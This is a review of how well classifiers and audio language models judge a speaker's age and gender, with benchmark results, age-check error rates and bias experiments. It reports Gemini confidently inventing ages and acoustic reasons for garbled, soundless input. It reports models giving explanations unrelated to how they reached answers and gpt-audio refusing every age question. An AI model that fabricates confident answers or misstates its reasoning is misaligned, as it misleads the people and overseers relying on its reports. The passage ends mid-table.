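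The figures for CMU Kids are hard to believe. Adults misjudge young children's ages by more than a year and a half on average, and boys and girls have much the same pitch. CMU Kids has 5,180 recordings from only 76 children, about 68 each. Sinha and colleagues used 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing, but do not say that they kept each child's recordings in only one set. If the same children were in both sets, the test partly measured speaker recognition. Even a classifier using plain MFCCs got 90% of the ages right, which also suggests such an overlap. The PFSTAR figures are more plausible, but that test has just 129 recordings.

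A program that has to tell children from adults can also fail on women. For *Prosodic signatures of ASD severity and developmental delay in preschoolers*, a study of autism, researchers trained software to separate children's voices from those of male examiners, then tested it on recordings of children and three female examiners. It still recognised 82% of the children's speech but classified only 33% of the women's speech as adult. Three women are a small sample, but the software clearly failed because all the adults in its training data were men, so it had learned to classify high voices as children's.

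Age estimates for old speakers should be too low, because they crowd towards the average. Researchers have too few old speakers to measure by how much. The oldest speaker in *VoxKnesset* and in HPP-Voice is 81 and the oldest in Timit is 76, so three of the four collections have almost no speakers in their eighties and none in their nineties.

### Transgender and non-binary speakers

Netzorg, Cote and colleagues (2024), in *Speech After Gender*, had three trans-feminine voice teachers read six sentences in up to 27 voices each, combining low, medium and high settings of pitch, resonance and "weight", a voice-training term for how heavy or buzzy a voice sounds. The researchers then trained two gender classifiers on ordinary voices, each of which gives a score from 0 (female) to 1 (male). On ordinary voices, the classifier using speaker embeddings from the NeMo toolkit was right 99.1% of the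 time, and the one using embeddings from SpeechBrain was right 97.0% of the time.

| Pitch | Resonance | Average score, NeMo | Average score, SpeechBrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Low | High | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| High | Low | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| High | High | 0.32 | 0.25 |

For each of the three teachers, the scores for single voices covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1, so the result depended on which voice the teacher used. With SpeechBrain, raising resonance from low to high changed the average score more than raising pitch did, whereas human listeners rely mostly on pitch. But the teachers set their own levels, so the step from low to high may have been smaller for pitch than for resonance.

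These recordings show how far a trained speaker can move a classifier, but not how often classifiers are wrong about transgender people in daily life. Measuring that requires many speakers using their everyday voices, and researchers have few. The 45 studies that Rosi and McGettigan reviewed had 43 speakers on average, and the largest had 251, of whom 19 were transgender women, 10 transgender men and 11 non-binary people. With groups this small, one more mistake changes a group's error rate by five to ten percentage points. The same shortage affects research on transcription. *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles* (2024) compares error rates for men and for speakers who chose "other" in only five languages, and describes the comparison as exploratory.

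Netzorg and colleagues report that feminising hormone therapy, unlike testosterone, does not change the voice. A trans woman without voice training or surgery will often have the pitch and resonance of a typical man, in which case a classifier that works as intended will label her male.

A program that can answer only "male" or "female" is wrong about every non-binary speaker. In the sample of 251 speakers, no such program could match more than 95.6% of the speakers' own descriptions, however good its training data. Sanchez and colleagues, who reviewed 107 papers, 12 of them about automatic gender recognition, argue that such programs assign a gender instead of recognising one, so the errors fall on the same people every time. They add that a program good at detecting the sex a person was assigned at birth could expose transgender people to discrimination. This danger grows as accuracy improves.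 Higher accuracy therefore does not help these speakers, though developers often treat gender, unlike age, as a solved problem.

### Changing the voice on purpose

Untrained people can also shift the cues. Cartei and colleagues asked 32 students to read aloud normally, then as femininely as possible and as masculinely as possible. The table gives the averages for single words.

| | Normal | Feminine | Masculine |
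|---|---|---|---|
| Men's pitch (F0) | 108 Hz | 152 Hz | 103 Hz |
| Women's pitch (F0) | 202 Hz | 257 Hz | 186 Hz |
| Men's formant spacing | 1,022 Hz | 1,080 Hz | 990 Hz |
| Women's formant spacing | 1,182 Hz | 1,195 Hz | 1,131 Hz |

The halfway point between the men's and women's normal pitch is 155 Hz. If each group's values follow a bell curve, about 47% of the men were above it when they tried to sound feminine, compared with almost none in their normal voices. Only about 11% of the women got below it when they tried to sound masculine. The women did better with resonance, as about 31% of them got below the halfway point in formant spacing, up from 6% in their normal voices. About 35% of the men got above it, up from 7%. By the tube formula, the men shortened their vocal tracts from 17.1 to 16.2 centimetres and the women lengthened theirs from 14.8 to 15.5.

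Speakers were less able to sustain a lower pitch over a longer text. When they tried to sound masculine while reading a 168-word passage, men lowered their pitch by 0.6% and women by 2.3%, compared with 7% and 18% for a short sentence in Cartei and colleagues' figures. They sustained a feminine voice more easily, with men raising their pitch by 28% and women by 20%. A program that analyses several minutes of speech should be harder to fool than one that analyses a single sentence, at least for amateurs.

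Software can do the same job without effort. To move the average man in this experiment to the women's averages, a voice changer has to raise the pitch by 88% and the formants by 16%, a kind of resynthesis that researchers use in listening experiments. This will fool any program that measures only pitch and formants. More complicated classifiers may pick up other traces, because some voice changers don't alter a person's way of speaking. Feng and colleagues tested FreeVC, which converts one person's recording into another person's voice, on British speakers with American target voices. An accent classifier gave the original recordings a British score of 55% and the converted ones 60%. VALLE-X, which generates new speech from a transcript, lowered the British score to 2%. The Knesset results suggest that part of the age signal is also in speaking habits, so it might survive conversion by a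 program like FreeVC, but this test measured only accent.

Cloned voices are a worse problem for anyone who wants to know about the person at the keyboard. The title of *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* gives its main result. If a 13-year-old typed a sentence and a clone of a 40-year-old's voice read it out, a perfect age estimator would correctly give the voice's age as 40, and the child would pass an age check meant for adults.

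### Judging who is under 18

An obvious use for an age estimator is enforcing age limits. Suppose its errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, with an MAE of 5 years, which is close to the best result in the Knesset study. The standard deviation is then 5 × √(π/2), or about 6.3 years. To pass for 18, a 15-year-old has to be overestimated by at least three years, or 0.48 standard deviations, which happens about 32% of the time.

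The usual remedy is a safety margin. A service with a minimum age of 18 can require an estimated age of 21 or 25 and ask anyone whose estimate is lower for an identity document. The table shows the share of speakers who pass.

| True age | Must sound 18 | Must sound 21 | Must sound 25 | Must sound 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 32% | 17% | 6% | 1% |
| 17 | 44% | 26% | 10% | 2% |
| 20 | 63% | 44% | 21% | 6% |
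| 25 | 87% | 74% | 50% | 21% |
| 30 | 97% | 92% | 79% | 50% |
| 40 | over 99% | over 99% | 99% | 94% |

A service with 900 users aged 25 and 100 aged 15 would admit 32 of the teenagers and turn away 119 adults if it required an estimated age of at least 18. If it required 25, it would admit only 6 teenagers, but 450 adults would have to show a document. To keep out 99% of 15-year-olds, it would have to require an estimated age of nearly 30, and four out of five 25-year-olds would then fail.

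Retries weaken any margin. If the requirement is 18 and a 15-year-old can try five times, the chance of passing at least once is 85%, assuming the errors are independent. In practice the chance would be lower because a child who sounds young will do so on most attempts, though one who happens to sound 20 will pass nearly every time.

The model also makes age estimation look more accurate than the evidence suggests. It assumes errors centred on the true age, while real estimates are pulled towards the average age in the training data, which is well above 18 in most collections. If a program overestimated 15-year-olds by five years on average, with the same spread, it would classify 63% of them as 18 or older. The error of five years also comes from tests on adults. Speakers in *VoxKnesset*, Timit and HPP-Voice are all at least 19, the youngest band in *Vox-Profile* runs up to 30, and the children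 aged 5 to 10 in the tests by Stewart and colleagues are too young to be the difficult cases. A boy of 15 whose voice has finished breaking can have the same pitch as a man of 30, so the error near the age limit could easily be larger than five years.

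## Audio language models asked for a speaker's age or gender

Unlike a classifier, which answers only the question it was trained on, an audio language model accepts any question about a recording, so anyone who can upload a clip can ask how old the speaker is. These models usually identify an adult's gender correctly, but their guesses about age are often little better than chance. They usually explain their answers in terms of pitch and resonance, but these explanations may be unrelated to how they reached the answers.

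### How a voice reaches the language model

*Qwen-Audio* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes one such model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its audio encoder is a version of Whisper, a network trained to transcribe and translate speech. The encoder takes a spectrogram with 80 frequency bands and turns every 40 milliseconds of sound into one embedding, so a ten-second clip becomes 250 embeddings. A component usually called a projector then converts each embedding to the length that the language model uses for a piece of text, here 4,096 numbers.

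Training adjusts the whole system to make the correct next piece of text as probable as possible, given the sound and the text so far. The model therefore learns to transcribe when the correct text is a transcript, and to name a gender when the correct text is a word such as "female".

Whisper's encoder keeps some information about the speaker, even though it only has to produce transcripts. According to Chu and colleagues, its embeddings also carry information about background noise, and other researchers have recovered the original speech from them. One likely reason the encoder keeps speaker information is that the same vowel has higher formants when a child says it than when a man does, so a network needs some estimate of the speaker's vocal tract to identify the vowel.

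Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026), in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, tested how much of this remains in Qwen2-Audio, a later model in the same family. They trained a simple classifier on each encoder layer's embeddings. From layer 13 on, it identified the speaker's gender correctly every time, and it could still do so after the projector. The language model therefore receives the speaker's gender along with the words.

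*Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that a speaker's gender becomes harder to detect from one layer to the next in the model Kimi-Audio, and that this happens faster than in Qwen2.5-Omni. After extra training, the models' internal representations of clips grouped more clearly by speaker age and gender, but Kimi-Audio's improvement on gender carried over poorly to new speakers.

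Some developers train audio language models directly to recognize a speaker's age and gender. Chu and colleagues list more than 30 training tasks for Qwen-Audio, including speaker gender recognition and age prediction, with about 4,800 hours of audio each, compared with 30,000 hours for ordinary speech recognition. *Audio-FLAN* (2025), a collection of instructions for training audio models, includes both tasks, and *SpeakerLLM* (2026) is a model trained on ten age bands from "1–7" to "76+". Wang and colleagues call the ability to profile speakers an emergent property of training on huge amounts of audio, meaning that nobody set out to teach it. That may be true of income or education, but it is at best half true of age and gender. Because some models are trained on both tasks, the poor results on age are more surprising than the good ones on gender.

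### Thirteen models on 22,064 clips

*HearSay*, the benchmark that Wang and colleagues published in January 2026, covers age, gender, accent, weight, health, education, income and social stratum. Most of its 22,064 clips come from public lectures. The researchers took the labels from the speakers' official biographies, using only facts stated outright. For age, they added interviews with celebrities whose birth dates are known. They told each of 13 models to ignore the words, judge the trait from the sound and briefly explain the answer. Another language model then decided whether the answer matched the label.

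The nine models that Wang and colleagues class as open source identified the speaker's gender correctly 92.9% of the time on average, ranging from 79% for Phi-4-Multimodal to 96% for MERaLiON. The four closed models averaged 66%, mostly because GPT-4o Audio seldom gave a usable answer. Classifiers trained for the task reach about 98% on adults, but they were tested on different recordings.

The open models averaged 30.5% accuracy on age, and all but one scored between 21% and 50%. The published examples use four age groups: young adult, middle-aged, senior and elderly. If those are the only groups and they are equally large, random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

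The scoring makes the age figures hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues present "teens" as a correct answer for a young adult, and 50 to 60 as correct for both a senior speaker and an elderly one. Yet Qwen-Omni-Turbo refused almost no questions and scored only 5%, about a fifth of what a program would have scored by naming the same group every time. The judge must often have rejected the form of the model's answers.

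The celebrity interviews are another reason for doubt because they come from VoxCeleb, which developers also use for training (*SpeakerLLM* takes its age labels from it). Some models' training data may therefore already include these speakers.

Wang and colleagues used two controls to check that the models relied on the sound. In the first, models saw only a transcript, and even the best scores fell well below random guessing. A model that learns nothing from the words but still guesses should score at chance. The models probably often answered that a transcript could not settle the question, and Wang and colleagues count every refusal as wrong. The control therefore provides little evidence about how much the words reveal.

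The second control was an empty recording. Some of the stronger models, such as Qwen3-Omni-Flash, strongly favoured one answer when there was no sound and gave it less often when there was a voice. Kimi-Audio and MERaLiON gave much the same mix of answers either way, which Wang and colleagues interpreted as guessing from habit. That can't be true for gender, since both models identified it correctly at least 95% of the time. The pattern must come mainly from traits such as income, which have little effect on the voice. Comparing mixes of answers can also mislead, because a model that answers "male" for half of all silent clips and half of all voices has the same mix in both cases, even if it classifies every voice correctly.

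### A leak that need not be true

*AudioTrust* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test of 14 models and reported that most of them leaked private traits more than 80% of the time.

This test counts any answer that names an age as a leak, "regardless of accuracy". Two language models scored each reply from 1 to 5, and people then checked the scores. A reply of "twenties" gets 1 whether the speaker is 25 or 55. A reply that the age cannot be inferred from the audio gets 3, and any score of 3 or higher counts as a refusal. The leakage rate therefore measures how often a model guesses, and the refusal rate includes replies that only claim the model is unable to tell.

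SALMONN refused questions about age 97% of the time, by far the highest rate of the 14 models, but it usually replied that the speaker's age could not be inferred from the recording. Nine of the other models refused at most 2% of the time.

The age test used 100 recordings from Common Voice, 20 for each decade from the teens to the fifties, and the models had to pick one of those five bands. Li and colleagues report that the leaked ages were right 23.6% of the time on average, compared with 20% for random guessing. With 100 recordings, a model that guesses at random will usually score between 12% and 28%, and only Step-Audio 2, with 36%, was clearly above that range. Most of these models revealed almost nothing about the speaker's real age, though a wrong guess can still harm someone if a company acts on it.

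The table compares eight models that appear in both benchmarks. Unlike *HearSay*, *AudioTrust* excludes refusals from its accuracy calculation. Li and colleagues did not test gender as a private trait.

| Model | Gender, Wang and colleagues | Age, Wang and colleagues | Age, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 95% | 23% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 94% | 27% | 29% |
| Kimi-Audio | 95% | 37% | 22% |
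| Step-Audio 2 | 95% | 44% | 36% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 90% | 50% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 16% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 39% | 20% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 4% | 3% | 23% |
| *Random guessing* | 50% | about 25% | 20% |

The two benchmarks differ on which models infer age well. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Flash by 23 points in one and lost by 9 in the other. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

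### Children under 13

Neither benchmark has an age group for young children, but in November 2026 Stewart and colleagues tested whether models can tell that a child is under 13 or under 18, the ages that most rules about children online depend on. They used recordings of 28 children aged 5 to 10 talking to voice assistants, and of 250 pupils aged about 8 to 11 talking in class. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, and OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio Preview and its successor, gpt-audio.

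For each clip, the researchers asked whether the speaker was over 13, whether they were over 18, and how old they were, repeating each question three times. Every child was under 13, so any "yes" was an error. The table shows how often the models wrongly said a child was over 13, excluding refusals and technical failures.

| Recordings | Gemini | GPT-4o Preview | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 5–10, scripted, 6 seconds | 3.6% | – | 23.8% |
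| Ages 5–10, spontaneous, 6 seconds | 9.5% | – | 39.5% |
| Ages 5–10, scripted, with and without noise | 6.1% | – | 17.4% |
| Ages 8–11, spontaneous, 30 seconds | 11.6% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| Ages 8–11, spontaneous, 6 seconds | 15.5% | 42.5% | 29.7% |

No law specifies a maximum error rate, so Stewart and colleagues chose their own limits of 5% for the question about age 13 and 1% for the question about age 18. Only three of the 12 results in the table meet the first limit, and two of 12 meet the second. Every model that gave answers classified some of these children as over 18.

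Background noise had little effect on Gemini's age estimates. Adding sounds from classrooms, coffee shops and city streets to the clean recordings shifted its average estimate by at most 1.3 years. Clip length and the kind of speech mattered more.

A child who can try again is much more likely to get a wrong answer at least once than the table suggests. In the noise experiment, Gemini judged whether each child was under 13 up to 27 times. It was wrong 6.1% of the time overall, but wrong at least once for 67.9% of the children. That figure would have been about 82% if the errors had been independent, but the model repeatedly misjudged some children's voices.

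Gemini's numerical age estimates were off by 1.5 years on average, while always answering "7" would have been off by 1.1. Its estimates for individual children ranged from 3.3 to 13.3 years. Stewart and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who heard single syllables from speakers aged 5 to 18 were off by about 1.8 years. The listeners' result is more impressive because those speakers' ages spanned a range more than twice as wide as in Gemini's test, which makes a small average error harder to achieve.

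#### Sound against transcript

The models used the sound. When they had only a transcript of 30 seconds of classroom talk, Gemini and GPT-4o each judged the child to be over 13 in 52% of answers, compared with 11.6% and 2.5% when they had the recording. The recordings also lowered the estimated ages, by 2.2 years for Gemini, 1.0 for GPT-4o and 7.0 for Nemotron.

Shorter transcripts made the estimates worse. Gemini's average rose from 11.3 years for 30 seconds of text to 16.2 for six seconds, and Nemotron's from 14.9 to 22.4. A few ordinary words give little sign that the speaker is a child, and most of the text language models are trained on was presumably written by adults. Products that still pass on only a transcript would therefore often mistake a nine-year-old for a teenager or an adult.

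#### Contradictory answers

In 264 of 8,340 pairs of answers (3.2%), a model's two answers contradicted each other, putting the same child over 18 but not over 13.

Nemotron's yes-or-no answers were also inconsistent with its age estimates. On spontaneous speech from the younger children, it answered that the speaker was over 13 for 39.5% of clips, but its age estimate was over 13 for only 8.9%. With six-second transcripts, its average estimate was 22.4 years, yet it answered that the speaker was over 13 only 1.2% of the time.

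The 1.2% score is close to meaningless because the study included no teenagers or adults, so a model that answered "no" to everything would have a perfect record. The results can show how often children pass as older, but not how often a model would turn away a real 20-year-old.

#### Counting the questions that got no answer

When the model gives no answer, a product can treat the user as a child, which Stewart and colleagues call failing safe, or as an adult, which they call failing open. GPT-4o answered in only about 260 of 750 attempts on the six-second classroom clips. Its error rate was 42.5% among those answers, 14.7% if every missing answer counts as "child" and 80.1% if every missing answer counts as "adult". Many of the other attempts failed because OpenAI's service limits how many requests a customer can send, which has nothing to do with children's voices.

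The extreme case is gpt-audio, which refused both yes-or-no questions on all 924 attempts at each. Its error rate is therefore 0% or 100%, depending on whether refusals count as errors. When the researchers asked it for an age, it sometimes said it was ready to help and asked for the clip, although they had already sent it.

#### Asking twice

Given these contradictions, a simple improvement is to treat a speaker as over 13 only if the model both answers "yes" and estimates an age of at least 13. This rule brought the error rate on recordings below 3% in 10 of 12 cases. Both exceptions were with Nemotron, which had error rates of 6.6% on the younger children's spontaneous speech and 13.8% on the six-second classroom clips.

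The rule works because Nemotron tends to get the two questions wrong on different clips, but the errors aren't independent. On the six-second clips, it got one question wrong 29.8% of the time and the other 23.1%. If the errors were independent, it would get both wrong about 6.9% of the time, half the rate that Stewart and colleagues measured. Repeated attempts also weaken the check, since 23.6% of these children passed at least once in three tries. Teenagers and adults would also have to meet both conditions, so more of them would fail than with either question alone, but this study cannot show how many.

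### Whether the stated reasons can be trusted

When a model says that a speaker is about 50 because the voice is deep and resonant, it seems to have based its answer on the audio. An accident in the study of children let Stewart and colleagues test that assumption.

The software used to send recordings to Gemini converted them into text characters, which the receiving computer converts back. A fault in one version of Google's software library applied the conversion twice, so Gemini received unreadable characters instead of sound. Gemini reported no problem and gave an age in the usual format for 70 of 84 scripted clips. It described children between 5 and 10 as having the resonant pitch of mature adults. Its estimates averaged 36.8 years, while the children's average age was 7.4.

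The researchers spent months looking for a cause in the recordings. They matched the sampling rates, removed noise from one collection and added it to the other, but none of these changes moved the average by more than two years. They found the fault when they examined the data their computer sent, which was exactly a third longer than it should have been. With a newer version of the library, Gemini's estimate for one seven-year-old fell from 48 to 7.

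A stated reason is good evidence only if the model would be much less likely to give it when the reason is false. Gemini gave an estimate for 83% of the clips when it had no sound, and it refused none once the software worked. A confident answer with a reason attached was therefore only about 1.2 times as likely when the model had received a voice. The figure of 36.8 years is also notable because it falls within the range of 35 to 40 on which listeners' guesses centred in 1934, and close to where other models' guesses cluster.

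The episode doesn't prove that Gemini's reasons are false when it does receive audio. Garbled characters are an unusual input, and a model may do better with a proper recording. But the text of the answer gave no sign of whether Gemini had received the audio, and an employee reading a customer's profile couldn't tell either.

The reasons models gave for real voices are not reassuring either. Wang and colleagues print explanations for two speakers, one senior and one elderly, that are identical except for the last word. Each puts the speaker at 50 to 60 because of a deeper pitch and a more resonant quality, which the first calls typical of older men and the second of older women. But men's pitch rises after 60, so a deep voice does not indicate that a man is old. The explanation for the man repeats a common belief about ageing voices, and the model might have given it whatever he sounded like.

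*AURAL* (2026) trains speech models on written reasoning from stronger "teacher" models, and warns that this reasoning may include the teachers' biased impressions of age, gender or accent. A model trained this way learns what an explanation should sound like, which is a separate skill from measuring pitch.

Asking a model for reasons before its answer does not reliably improve accuracy. Wang and colleagues had models describe the relevant features of the voice before naming the trait. Qwen3-Omni-Flash became 22 percentage points more accurate on accent, but Kimi-Audio became 14 points less accurate on income and Qwen2.5-Omni 24 points less accurate on weight. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Man Behind the Sound*, also found that audio models do poorly with long answers and invent more in them than the best text-only models do.

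Changing one feature of a recording and checking whether the answer changes is a better way to learn what drives the answer than relying on the model's stated reason. Researchers could, for example, raise a speaker's F0 by resynthesis without changing anything else. If the model still answered "50, because the voice is deep", its reason would be wrong. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) points out that the evidence on whether written reasoning reflects how a model reached its answer comes from text-only models and may not hold for models that take in sound.

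Banerjee and colleagues paired voices with text that named the wrong gender, such as a woman's voice with text describing a male speaker. Six models followed the text 71% to 98% of the time. Qwen2-Audio did so 95% of the time, even though its encoder had captured the speaker's gender perfectly.

They then had Qwen2-Audio describe about 30 of these speakers, and every description gave the false gender. When they stopped the middle layers of the language model from drawing on the false claim while it wrote, 57% of the descriptions gave the right gender and the rest still gave the false one, so the text had been overriding the voice. The recordings were acted, the sample was small, and the researchers traced the mechanism in only one model. Still, a company that sends a customer's name or title along with a call could get back the gender that the name or title suggests, with a description of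 the voice to match.

### What developers tell their models to refuse

Developers choose which questions about a speaker to train their models to decline. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published with one of the first widely used models to take in speech directly, sorts these questions into two kinds.

OpenAI distinguishes two kinds of conclusions about a speaker. Ungrounded inferences are conclusions that the audio alone could not support, such as those about race, occupation, religious beliefs, intelligence, gender identity or criminal history. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to make them. Sensitive trait attributions are conclusions that the audio could plausibly support, such as those about accent or nationality. GPT-4o was supposed to answer these questions cautiously, for instance by saying that the speaker sounds like they have a British accent. In OpenAI's own test, an early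 version handled such questions correctly 60% of the time and the released version 84%.

Neither list of examples includes age or apparent gender. Sanchez and colleagues would agree with putting gender identity among the things that a voice cannot reveal. But a recording supports a guess about apparent gender better than a guess about nationality, so by OpenAI's own definitions apparent gender would belong in the second group, with a cautious answer such as "the voice sounds female". Age is harder to place, because a voice can support "probably an adult", but the results above give little support for "in her forties".

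GPT-4o's behaviour only partly fits this policy. In *HearSay* it refused 63% of questions about gender and 26% of questions about age, which might be expected if OpenAI had trained it to refuse questions about gender but not age. However, it answered only 4% of the gender questions correctly, and the remaining third of its replies were counted as neither refusals nor correct answers. Random guessing would have been right on about half of the questions it didn't refuse, so many of these replies were probably not guesses. The judging model may have failed to classify them as refusals.

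GPT-4o's refusals on age varied even more. GPT-4o Audio refused 2% of the age questions in *AudioTrust*. In the study of children, GPT-4o Audio Preview refused to estimate an age for 81% of the scripted clips of 5- to 10-year-olds, but for none of the 30-second classroom recordings of slightly older children. No single rule about age would produce all three figures. The wording of the question, the length of the clip and the speaker's apparent age may all have played a part.

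In *HearSay*, open models refused 0.8% of questions about a speaker's age and 0.6% about gender, but 20% about income. Their developers had evidently trained some of them to treat certain traits as private, but not age or gender. Adding a written instruction to avoid speculating about sensitive traits raised the average refusal rate across six models from 1% to 32% for age, but the rate for gender stayed below 1%.

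Such instructions also have unpredictable effects. Wang and colleagues' instruction raised Kimi-Audio's refusal rate on questions about age from less than 1% to 98%. Li and colleagues' instruction, which called age private information, lowered the model's refusal rate from 45% to 26%. A company that relies on such an instruction to stop profiling would have to test the exact wording on the model it uses.

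The test would also have to be repeated whenever the model changed. OpenAI's 2024 policy describes a model that the company has since replaced, at least for developers. In May 2026, while Stewart and colleagues were still collecting data, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o Audio Preview with gpt-audio. The old model had refused 94% of the questions about age 13 on the same scripted clips, and the new one refused all of them. The researchers could not tell whether a stricter policy or a second technical fault was responsible.

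Policies written since then depend more on the purpose of the guess. The training data for *AURAL*, from October 2026, may mention a speaker's apparent age or gender only where it affects the reply, for example when a child's voice calls for simpler words. Stewart and colleagues note that OpenAI and Meta now predict users' ages to decide which safeguards apply. A company may therefore want its model to decline when a user asks how old a stranger sounds, even though its software estimates that user's age.

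Refusing to state a speaker's gender also doesn't remove that information from the model's input. Qwen2-Audio's language model receives the speaker's gender with every recording, whether or not anyone asks about it, and this information can affect its answers to other questions.

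## Experiments on how a speaker's voice changes a model's answers

Researchers test whether a speaker's voice changes answers that have nothing to do with age or gender by giving a model the same words in different voices. If a man and a woman say the same sentence and the model recommends different jobs for them, the difference can't come from the words.

Some researchers use recordings of many people reading the same sentence, but those readers also differ in accent, speed and microphone. Speech generators give more control, though they may pronounce words less clearly in some voices than in others. *From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (2026) used voice conversion to let participants experience the same conversation with another accent or apparent gender. Participants described differences in tone, helpfulness and respect. The answers also varied in length and in how well they fitted the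 question.

A model may also answer differently when two similar men read the same sentence, so a fair test needs many voices in each group. Differences between groups count only if they are larger than differences within a group.

### Lawyer or legal assistant

Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026) report the largest experiment on gender, in *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*. They collected 1,370 clips of everyday speech, 970 real and 400 synthetic, averaging 12 seconds. Each clip of a woman had a matching clip of a man of similar age and accent saying the same words.

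Eight models each received one clip at a time and had to choose which of two terms better described the speaker. Twelve pairs were jobs in the same field, one held mostly by women in the United States and the other mostly by men, such as "legal assistant" and "lawyer". Another twelve were adjectives, such as "emotional" and "logical". Across three wordings of the question, each model gave 49,320 answers about jobs and the same number about adjectives.

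Holtermann and colleagues measured the bias with a log odds ratio:

LOR = ln [(men given male-typed terms × women given female-typed terms) / (women given male-typed terms × men given female-typed terms)]

Suppose a model hears 100 men and 100 women, and answers "lawyer" for 50 of the men and 35 of the women, and "legal assistant" for everyone else. The odds ratio is (50 × 65) / (35 × 50), or 1.86, and its natural logarithm is 0.62. If the model answered "legal assistant" for 90 people of each sex, the logarithm would be 0, because the answers would be split the same way for men and women. A negative value means the model's answers go against the stereotype.

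Gemini 2.5 Pro had a log odds ratio of 0.63 for jobs, about the same as in this example. To see whether the voice mattered more than a written sign of gender, the researchers also gave the models a transcript that began with a common man's or woman's name, followed by "says:". The table shows the four models they compared this way.

| Model | Jobs, voice | Jobs, name and text | Adjectives, voice | Adjectives, name and text |
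|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Three of the four models were more biased with the voice than with the name, while GPT-4o Audio was much less biased about jobs. GPT-4o Audio also refused to name any speaker's gender. Perhaps training it to refuse also made it use the voice less in other answers, but didn't change how it used a written name. Its ratio of 0.09 for voices is small but clearly above zero, so a model that refuses to state a speaker's gender can still treat speakers unequally.

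The other four models (Llama-Omni, Voxtral and two versions of MERaLiON) had ratios between −0.04 and 0.08. Holtermann and colleagues asked the models to name each speaker's gender, and the models that were right 80% of the time or less had ratios near zero. The researchers conclude that models learn to discriminate as they learn to recognise gender.

A model must be able to tell men from women to treat them differently, but it is less certain whether this ability is enough to produce bias. The comparison covers only seven models, and the most accurate ones were also among the largest. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, a MERaLiON model recognised gender 96% of the time, yet both MERaLiON versions showed hardly any bias in the seven-model comparison.

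The researchers also played two clips with identical words, one from a man and one from a woman, and asked the models to write a short profile of each speaker and assign them roles, such as leader and supporter. Gemini 2.5 Pro was far more likely to use "analytical" and "authoritative" for the men, and "engaging" and "collaborative" for the women. When choosing between a workshop on work and one on home or family, Gemini 2.5 Flash made about three stereotyped choices for every one that went the other way. The task shows which way a model leans, but it forces the model to treat the speakers differently, since it can't make both of them leader. A model that could decline or treat both alike might do so.

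Another weakness of multiple-choice tests is that the order of the options affects models' answers. The model in *When Voice Matters* (2025) avoided the first option even when it was the best answer, and did so more consistently when the voice was female. If a test always lists the options in the same order, this tendency can look like a gender stereotype.

### Changing the pitch

Holtermann and colleagues sorted their clips into eight equal groups by pitch. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the female-typed job for 49.9% of the lowest voices (84 to 104 Hz) and 68.2% of the highest (208 Hz and above). All eight models chose female-typed terms more often for the highest voices than for the lowest, by 2 to 18 percentage points. But the lowest voices belong almost entirely to men and the highest mostly to women, so this comparison can't separate the effect of pitch from the effects of other differences between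 male and female speakers.

The researchers therefore lowered the pitch of the highest voices in steps, from a median F0 of 219 Hz towards the lowest group's 99 Hz. In the adjective task, the share of female-typed answers fell as the pitch fell. At the best-matching step, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the female-typed adjective for 47.1% of the altered voices and 46.6% of the naturally low ones.

This shows that altering the sound changes the answers, but the effect may not be due to pitch alone, because the software lowered every frequency, including the formants. By the tube formula, shifting a voice from 219 to 99 Hz in this way makes a 15-centimetre vocal tract sound 33 centimetres long, which is longer than any human's. Cartei and Reby's method, which changes either pitch or formants and holds the other fixed, would separate their effects.

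The close match is also less impressive than it looks, because Holtermann and colleagues chose the best-matching step for each model before testing whether any difference remained. The processing also affected the answers. A shift too small to hear raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of female-typed adjectives for the lowest voices from 25% to 34%, a larger change than the original gap between the lowest and highest voices. To allow for this, the researchers applied the same shift to the comparison recordings.

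### Decisions about jobs and surgery

*Evaluating Bias in Spoken Dialogue LLMs for Real-World Decisions and Recommendations* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests decisions, which can harm people more directly than a choice of adjectives. The researchers generated short statements in which a speaker asks for a job, an award or an assignment, then produced them in young and old, male and female voices. They measured the average gap between groups in the probability of a "yes" to the same statement. GLM-4-Voice had the largest gaps, about 0.20 for both age and gender, and a Gemini 2.5 model had the smallest, 0.12 for age and 0.11 for gender.

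The score doesn't show which group benefits. It also lacks a baseline for speakers from the same group. Two young men reading the same statement might get different decisions almost as often as speakers from different groups. A gap of 0.20 could therefore come partly from the model's sensitivity to any change in the sound.

In a second test, Wu and colleagues took cases in which the models had turned everyone down, then pushed back for up to four more turns. Both models reversed their decisions most often for older men. Qwen2.5-Omni did so for 88% of older men, 71% of young men and 69% of young women, and GLM-4-Voice for 95%, 91% and 84%. The published comparison does not include older women.

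In *MedVoiceBias*, Tam and Chen had a speech generator read 170 patient descriptions in 36 voices each. Twelve voices imitated the Common Voice speakers they had selected as clearly young or old, and the rest imitated four young speakers in six styles, such as sad or whispering. Six models then decided whether each patient needed surgery, either answering directly or first working out the likely disease. The table shows how often the models recommended surgery, leaving out the emotional styles.

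| Model | Direct, young | Direct, old | Step by step, young | Step by step, old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 85.3% | 73.5% | 23.7% | 28.2% |
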